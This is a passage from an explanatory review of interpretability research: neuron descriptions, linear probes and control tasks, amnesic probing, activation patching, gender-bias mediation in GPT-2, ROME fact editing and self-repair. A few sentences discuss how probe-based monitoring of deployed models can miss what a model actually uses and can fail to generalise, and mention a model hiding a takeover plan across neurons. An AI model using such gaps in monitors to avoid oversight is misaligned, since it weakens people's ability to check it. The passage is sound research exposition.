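The finding that round shapes suppress the neuron supports the V better than a list of pointed objects does, because a person who has already thought of V shapes will see them in many pictures. The dobermann also supports the V, because a neuron for animal faces in general ought to respond to it. But the V doesn't entirely replace the old description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. Comparing cats and cars with equally pointed objects of other kinds would show how much the V explains. If the cats and cars activated the neuron much more strongly, "V shape" would explain well why they share a neuron but only partly explain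 what activates it.

*Zoom In* contains another famous example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The 2020 interpretation was that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to extract. 高允毅 reports that Cammarata's team traced the connections, cut some of them, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera symmetrically, as both dogs and cars can. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination that was supposed to encode the car, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

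### Recursive generalization against superposition

A shared shape can't explain every neuron that responds to several things. For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to one thing, then to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron started with "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was reasonable.

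The two hypotheses give opposite reasons why concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere, and a researcher can learn almost nothing from how they are grouped. Recursive generalization holds that they share it because the network treats them as similar. Hinton and colleagues gave a similar reason in 1986 for letting chimpanzees and gorillas have overlapping patterns, though they were describing patterns over many units, while Cammarata applies the idea to the history of a single neuron.

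Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models. When he trained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, on the same data and at the same size, between 99 and 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix concepts, an improvement that added no neurons should not have removed the mixing. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network divides them among several neurons.

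One experiment shrank an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 高允毅 reports that all ten neurons remained interpretable but were broader, with a single neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, one might have expected ten uninterpretable mixtures of features.

These results are evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but they don't carry over easily to language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 channels, about one per class. Curves are also a poor test of superposition, because they appear in most photographs and overlap is useful only for rare features. Rare features would be easiest to find in a language model that has to deal with thousands of obscure people and places. For such models,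 the essay's evidence is the audit.

Recursive generalization also risks being too easy to confirm. 高允毅 illustrates it with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers and eventually to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A patient auditor could use such loose links to connect almost any two concepts. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings during training, as Cammarata says he has done, guards against this because it records the order of the steps. Another safeguard would be to mix examples from two neurons without telling the auditor, and count how often the auditor still finds a single coherent function.

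### Why the 90% and the 1.7% are not like for like

News reports often set the new figure beside the one from 2023. The two measure different things.

| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What they counted | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| What it took to pass | Estimated activations correlate above 0.7 with the true ones | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
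| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 90% |

The most important difference between the audit and the 2023 test is the standard for passing. A neuron with an obvious main function, such as detecting legal language, would pass the audit but fail the 2023 test if its exact activation varied from token to token for reasons that no short description captures. Counting each pole separately also makes the audit easier to pass. A neuron that responded to cats when positive and to tax law when negative would have two unrelated functions, but it would count as two poles with one function each.

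Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. He drew 500 of its neurons at random and, as the Hindustan Times reports, judged that roughly seven in ten had a single main meaning. These are the same neurons that scored 1.7% in 2023, so most of the difference between the two headline figures must come from better tools and a different criterion, rather than from newer models being cleaner. Better tools surely account for some of it, since AI systems in 2026 can run follow-up experiments on a neuron, whereas GPT-4 wrote its description from a handful of passages. It is unclear how much they account for, but scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons with the old formula would show this.

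### Objections

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz (thezvi) called it a solid contribution that was overstated in places, and denied that interpretability had jumped from 1.7% to 90%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

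The essay already partly answers this. Cammarata accepts that the count depends on what one calls a single thing, but argues that why meanings share a neuron matters much more than how many there are. I think the right standard depends on what someone wants to do with the neuron. He has a point if the aim is to learn how a network organises what it has learned, because related meanings are informative and arbitrary ones are not. Nanda's stricter standard is the relevant one for monitoring a model by watching one neuron, since seeing the "iy" neuron become active would not reveal whether the text contained those letters or the phrase "do it yourself".

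Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Perfect descriptions of both neurons would not reveal the combination. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata hopes that each neuron researchers explain will make others easier to explain, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because it limits what its neighbours could be doing. This is plausible for connected neurons, but it remains a prediction.

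According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-authored the 2023 test of OpenAI's descriptions, told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. The same report cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as saying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be right, because a researcher could know the main function of nearly every neuron in a model and still have almost no idea how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

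Better measurement should settle part of the dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, returned to testing descriptions by prediction. It reported 95% accuracy at distinguishing passages in which a neuron was active from random text, which is easier than estimating the activation at every token. Outside Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study that will test the 90% claim directly.

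### Activations without outputs

If such a study confirmed the 90% figure, it would establish what makes neurons active. But a recording doesn't include their output weights, so two neurons with identical recordings could push the model towards opposite answers.

The omission can make a neuron look more important than it is, as with the well-described GPT-2 XL neurons whose activations Huang and colleagues swapped with little effect. It can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama 3.1 8B neuron that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John, and in both cases the neuron's output raises the score of "John". The automated description of the neuron's activations never mentions that name, and from the inputs alone the neuron would look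 polysemantic.

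## Probing: what can be decoded from a hidden vector

A probe can use every number in a hidden vector at once, whereas recording a single neuron gives only one number per token. Mueller and colleagues connect the spread of probing to the arrival of transformers between 2017 and 2019. These models outperformed their predecessors for reasons nobody understood.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

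Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden vector at layer 8 carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. She runs the model on a few thousand sentences, stores the vector h at each subject, and labels it singular or plural. She leaves the model's own weights alone and fits only a list of weights w and a constant b in

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that the correct labels get high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one list of weights per value, and the formula becomes softmax(Ah + b). Here A holds all the lists, and softmax is the formula that also turns a language model's logits into probabilities.

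The probe's score is the share of correct answers on examples not used to fit it. Those examples can't just be variants of the ones used for fitting. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes models for which of two events causes the other, therefore puts each question and its reversed version in the same set, either fitting or test. The score also needs a baseline. If 86% of words are not part of a name, a probe for names that scores 86% may just be answering "no" every time.

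A linear probe reads a direction, and a single coordinate is a special case of a direction. With enough data, a probe on the whole vector should therefore do at least as well as the best single coordinate, so if it does better, that is weak evidence that the model itself works with directions. The improvement can also be tiny, as it was over the sentiment neuron.

### Control tasks

A good score might be the probe's own work. If the hidden vector merely identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, even if the model never sorted words into nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorising a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs, and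 would then keep it in every sentence. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with its own hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task and could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may simply mean that the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

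Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that had looked selective by other measures and found that it still scored 74.48% on random tags. Control tasks assume that the hidden vector holds no information about the random labels, but because each word has a fixed label, a vector that identifies the word also holds information about its label. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what is in the vector as well as the power of the probe.

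Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

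### Decodable but unused

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Take a network whose hidden layer has two coordinates. Let x be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let the network write x into both coordinates, so that h = (x, x). The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is then

output = 2h₁ + 0h₂

A probe on either h₁ or h₂ alone scores 100%. Recording their values can't distinguish the two coordinates, because they're equal on every input. For a plural subject, the output is 2. Overwriting h₁ with −1 changes the output to −2, so the network now prefers "is", while overwriting h₂ with −1 leaves the output at 2.

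A probe trained on both coordinates doesn't help. Its predictions depend only on the sum of its two weights, and for a given sum, the usual penalty on squared weights is smallest when the two are equal. The fitted probe therefore gives half its weight to a coordinate that doesn't affect the output.

A probe can decode information from a network's hidden vectors even when that information was of no use in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the networks only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present in the networks' sentence vectors. Its accuracy was 82.79% for one recurrent network, compared with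 82.93% for a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. Experiments on whether the subject or the object was singular gave similar results.

Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the tense score fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In an artificial version of the task, the network compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer hidden units. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps some irrelevant details of its input because nothing in training removes them.

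These were small recurrent networks with a single narrow task. A language model has to predict every next word, and tense is bound to help with some of them, so the realistic question is whether the model uses the tense information at a given layer and position to produce a given output.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this question by removing a property from the hidden vector and checking whether the model became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction or directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. For one direction w of length 1, the deletion is

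h′ = h − (h·w)w

They repeated these steps until a new probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because deleting enough directions of any kind will damage a model.

The table gives results for the last layer of BERT. All figures are percentages except the number of directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%, because the input in this version of the test included the word it had to predict.

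| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

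Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage caused by deleting information about each property, though six is too few for a strong conclusion. A probe could find the starts of phrases quite accurately, yet deleting that information did no harm. Of the four properties compared, grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy and the largest apparent damage.

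The result for parts of speech is the most convincing, because random deletion lowered accuracy by under 5 points and targeted deletion lowered it by 32. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered fully. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so deleting 738 directions removes almost all the information in them, and accuracy also collapsed in the random control. The result for phrase starts applies only to the last layer. In a version of the test that hid the word to be predicted, deleting information about phrase starts from some middle layers did make predictions slightly worse, so BERT may use that information earlier and no longer use it by the last layer.

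BERT's part-of-speech information survived many rounds of deleting directions, so the first probe had found only one of many ways to read it. A single direction can therefore be too small a unit of analysis, as a single neuron may be.

Many later researchers deleted only the direction their probe had found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can't establish whether a model needs a property. In the two-coordinate network, h₁ and h₂ both hold the subject's number. Deleting h₁ ruins the output, while deleting h₂ has no effect, even though the network depends on the subject's number. Both experiments correctly identify which coordinate the output depends on, but neither removes the property from the layer, because the other coordinate still holds it.

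Jiang found the same pattern in small networks that he trained on three tasks. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction made a transformer lose close to a third of its accuracy, yet a new probe on the altered vectors still scored 100%. On the other two tasks, the networks lost at most about 5% when he deleted one direction, but this small loss didn't show that they could do without the property. When Jiang kept deleting directions until new probes failed or he reached a limit of 100, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78 and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

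This stricter test removes only what a linear probe can decode. In one training run, the accuracy of new probes fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved its task well, so the property may have survived in a nonlinear form. Elazar and colleagues add that a probe may rely on something merely correlated with the property, and the deletion would then remove that too.

### The gap in current models

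Larger and newer models have the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction of a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into learned features. It then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.10. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The features that ranked high only for alignment did affect the probe's output, so a monitoring team could see that output change while the model's answers stayed nearly the same.

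A model can also fail to use information that it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model had to report a value from earlier in its text and gave the wrong one. In one such setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. From that score alone, a researcher would have predicted good answers. Apart from rescaling, the model's own last step is also a linear readout of that layer, so the right value was present but mostly not along the directions that would have raised its logit enough.

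### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise the problem with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions on a ladder of three rungs. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself support a claim on a higher one. They illustrate the rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
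|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Overwriting them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it also covers new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this particular request. Would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this run | The change would work on other requests |

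Probing belongs on the first rung, along with recording neurons and listing the texts that activate a learned feature. Activation patching, which overwrites an activation with its value from another run, belongs on the second. The third rung is in some ways easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same request with one activation changed and everything else restored, while nobody can give the same patient both treatments. It is harder to decide what should stay fixed when later parts of the network react to the change.

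Joshi and colleagues list common ways in which researchers claim more than their evidence supports. A researcher may infer from a probe that the model uses a concept in its computation, or conclude that a concept has a single direction because a probe returned one. In intervention studies, a researcher may call a component "the" mechanism because replacing it changes the output, though other components could do the same job.

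In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They judged that 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method allowed, and that 12.4% were two rungs too high, typically because a probing result became a statement that the model "encodes" something. These percentages are uncertain because language models did the labelling, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong a claim was. Stricter rules about conventional phrases lowered the share of overstated claims to 47%. The study also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, putting it on the top rung in its labelling guide and on the bottom rung in its checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figures as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

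### Where a probe is enough

Probing needs one ordinary run per text to get the hidden vectors and a little computation to fit a linear classifier to them, whereas intervening needs a new run for every component and every replacement value. Researchers can therefore probe widely and then intervene on the most promising directions. According to Mueller and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues did this in 2018, using a probe's gradients to decide how to alter a network's activations. However, the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where intervening has the largest effect. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that Jiang trained to track brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

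Ravichander and colleagues consider a probe more informative when it fails to find a property than when it succeeds. If a good probe can't decode tense from a layer, later layers probably can't decode it from there either, although a linear probe would miss tense if it were encoded nonlinearly.

A probe can be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use the property the probe detects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to deployed versions of its Gemini models. Joshi and colleagues praise this line of work for wording that matches its evidence, because it reports how well the probes perform and makes no claim about how the model thinks. Monitoring does require the correlation between the hidden vector and the property to hold on the inputs the probe will meet in use, and the same line of work reports that probes can fail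 to generalise.

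## Intervention experiments: replacing an activation and measuring the output

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, is a common way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects.

### Patching step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents whether the subject of "The parents near the car" is singular or plural. The model should continue this prompt with "are" rather than "is". She writes a second prompt, "The parent near the car", which differs only in having a singular subject. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one matches a position in the other.

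Suppose a researcher runs the model on a first prompt, the source, and stores its activations. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is 4. She then runs a second prompt, the base, and the difference is −2. Finally, she runs the base again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one, and the model computes everything after that point from the altered value. The logit difference is now 2.5.

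Researchers often call the source run "clean" and the base run "corrupt", and put the result on a scale between the two:

effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the output, and 1 means that patching this single activation moved the output all the way to its clean value. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1, since a patch can push the output the wrong way or too far. Scores for different activations need not add up to 1. Two successive layers can both score 0.75, because the second may only pass on what it received from the first.

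The architecture determines some of the scores in advance. The prompts differ only at "parents", so copying the embedding at that position turns the base run into the source run and scores exactly 1. Copying the residual stream there after the last layer scores 0, because the model predicts the verb from the vector at "car" and no attention block remains to move the grammatical number to that position. At "car", the score goes from 0 at the embedding to 1 after the last layer. The experiment shows where the scores change between these endpoints. If the score at "parents" falls and the score at "car" rises around layer 12, attention moves the grammatical number from "parents" to "car" at about that depth.

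The logit difference is a convenient measure because each block's output adds to the logits, apart from the final normalisation. Equal changes in the logit difference can produce unequal changes in probability. If "are" and "is" were the only options, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of "are" from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two points.

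In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches an activation and compares the patch's result with that of the same swap in a proposed causal model of the task. The patch can replace the whole vector or only its component in a subspace.

### What to put in the activation's place

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 after plural subjects and 3 after singular ones, with an average of 4 over a balanced set of texts. Higher activations push the model's output further towards "are". On a plural prompt, a researcher can replace the 5 in different ways to answer different questions.

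| Replacement | New value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the neuron contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean over many texts | 4 | What if the neuron said nothing particular about this text? |
| Resampling from a random text | 3 or 5 | What if the neuron carried information about some other text? |
| Patching from a chosen source | 3 | What if the neuron carried the opposite number, with everything before it unchanged? |

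Zeroing is the most extreme choice here, although it sounds the most neutral. The neuron is never at 0 on these texts, so zeroing pushes it well below its singular value of 3. On a singular prompt, this makes "is" even more likely. The researcher could conclude that the neuron harms the model's answers on singular prompts, when it only distinguishes singular from plural.

Replacing a single neuron's activation with its mean avoids this problem, but the mean of a whole vector may be a combination of values that never occurs in a real run. Resampling always inserts values that the model produces, but a single draw may match the original value and change nothing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore averaged over 15 other prompts, and still found large differences between draws. Choosing a particular source prompt gives the most specific test, but the patch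 can only reveal features that differ between the two prompts. If both subjects are people, for example, it can't reveal that the neuron also tracks whether the subject is a person.

These differences matter in practice: zeroing and resampling the same MLP neurons can lead to different conclusions.

### Restoring and destroying

The patch in the first example restored a clean activation in a corrupt run. A researcher can also start from the clean run and either ablate an activation or patch in its value from the corrupt run.

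Mueller and colleagues quote a definition by the philosopher David Lewis, in which an effect causally depends on an event if the effect would occur when the event does and would not occur when the event does not. Restoring an activation tests the first condition, roughly whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour. Destroying it tests the second, whether the activation is necessary.

Either test alone can miss a component that affects the output. For example, two networks might each have components a and b that are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run.

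| The output is 1 if | Restore a in the corrupt run | Destroy a in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| a or b is 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| a and b are both 1 | Output stays at 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

Someone who only destroyed components one at a time in the "or" network would wrongly conclude that neither matters, as would someone who only restored them one at a time in the "and" network. Destroying both at once in the "or" network would show that each can back up the other, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to try.

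"Sufficient" also has a restricted meaning here. A corrupt run still contains everything that the two prompts share, including the information that a form of "to be" should come next. Restoring an activation can therefore show that it is enough to change "is" to "are" in that run, but not that it would produce "are" on its own. Necessity depends on the replacement, because an activation may turn out to be necessary when the researcher replaces it with zero but not when she replaces it with the mean.

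### Mediation and gender bias in GPT-2

A drug might give patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it might also affect the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models, with a change to the prompt in place of the drug and a component of the model in place of the aspirin.

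One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y was 13.1. For a component z, they defined three effects:

- total effect = y(text "man") / y(text "nurse") − 1
- direct effect = y(text "man", z as it was for "nurse") / y(text "nurse") − 1
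- indirect effect = y(text "nurse", z as it was for "man") / y(text "nurse") − 1

In the example, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect is measured by activation patching from a chosen source, but on a different scale. The direct effect is the effect that the change in wording still has when the component is kept from responding to it.

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For professions that people associate with men, such as "doctor", they replaced the profession with "woman" and inverted the ratio. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

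They then intervened on individual coordinates of each layer's hidden vector at the profession word, which they called neurons, although these are not MLP activations. They ranked the coordinates by individual indirect effect and replaced the highest-ranked ones together. Replacing about 4% of the coordinates matched the effect of replacing them all, and many of the others reduced the effect. However, 57% of the selected coordinates were in the embedding or the first layer. The two prompts differ only in the profession word, so replacing its embedding is close to replacing the word itself, and large effects there are weak evidence of how later layers process gender.

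Replacing all the coordinates at once had an effect of 112.3, while the individual effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically, but some of the gap may come from the measure. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If two coordinates each make the ratio ten times larger, their individual effects are 9 and 9, and their joint effect is 99, even though neither coordinate changes the other's contribution.

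To study attention heads, researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". "She" refers to the nurse if the sentence continues "was caring" and to the farmer if it continues "was screaming". The researchers changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights from that word to the rest of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three strongest heads, one attended to the stereotypical candidate, one to the words after it, and one to the other candidate.

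Unlike the coordinates, the heads had nearly additive effects. Across five sizes of GPT-2, their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by between 0.7 and 11.3%. This could mean that heads work more independently than coordinates do, or it could reflect the small size of the effects, because multiplying and adding small changes give nearly the same answer. In GPT-2 small, the total effect was only 0.25 on the 87 sentences left after the researchers removed those with negative or very small effects, and 0.115 on all 160.

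### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used restoration to look for where a model recalls a fact, a method they called causal tracing. GPT-2 XL should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For the corrupt run, they kept the same prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This removed most of the information about which building the prompt named. Then they restored one hidden vector at a time from the clean run.

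Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector near the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of this loss, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name also helped in the middle layers, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token instead recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

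Meng and colleagues then restored a hidden vector at the subject while holding the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while the effect of restoring it at higher layers barely changed. Holding the attention blocks in their corrupted state did not produce this pattern. Information from the lower layers therefore had to pass through the middle MLPs to affect the answer. They proposed that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

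To test the proposal, they tried to change facts by editing one MLP block's down-projection matrix W. They treated W as a memory that returns a value Wk for a key k, where the key is the pattern of activations over all the block's neurons at the last token of the subject. To make the block return a new value v, such as one that leads to "Paris", they computed

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

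Multiplying out gives W′k = v. The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it changes the values for other keys as little as possible. This method, called ROME, treats the whole pattern of activations across the neurons as the key, whereas an earlier proposal gave each neuron its own key and value.

ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases. But plain fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so success on the edited statement was poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Meng and colleagues placed more weight on whether an edit carried over to paraphrases without altering other facts.

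In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates the fact. They separately traced 652 facts for which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already gave the correct answer. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually target. They then applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

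Facts with a high tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should have been if tracing located the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Knowing which layer had been edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those last figures are less damning than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. This objection applies less to Hase and colleagues' other experiments, which added three editing methods and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at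 most 3.2 percentage points. Its largest contribution was on the editing task closest to tracing, which was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject.

The result undermines the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. It also undermines the common practice of editing a component and treating a change in behaviour as confirmation of the localisation. The same edit might have worked equally well ten layers away, and the researcher would find out only by trying it there.

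Causal tracing measures which hidden vectors carry the information in a particular run, while an edit changes weights so that the model will produce something else. An edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others, so an edit's success at a layer that tracing did not identify does not show that tracing was wrong. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact. Their finding about position also stands, since ROME, their editing method, works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues note that they studied only short factual prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

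### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating (removing) a component often does much less damage than the component's own output would suggest, so the damage may not be a simple measure of the component's importance.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the amount that a layer's output adds to the top answer's logit when every other layer's output is held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. Vig and colleagues use these terms differently because they start from a change to the text, whereas this experiment starts from a change to a component. Their indirect effect for a component corresponds to its total effect here.

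In most layers, the total effect of ablating a block was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation removes the block's own contribution and may also disrupt later blocks that depend on it. Later blocks compensated for the loss. For example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. Ablating a block that contributes 3 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.9, and a researcher who relied on ablation alone would underestimate the block's contribution by more than a factor of three.

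McGrath and colleagues named this form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Researchers studying GPT-2 small had earlier found backup attention heads and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. It remained unclear why training would produce a capacity to withstand damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself might occasionally break components.

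### Is anything being repaired?

The puzzle disappears if the later components follow the same rule whether or not the model is damaged. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the logit and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the early one adds. In an ordinary run, they contribute 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3, as in the previous example, even though this model has no backup.

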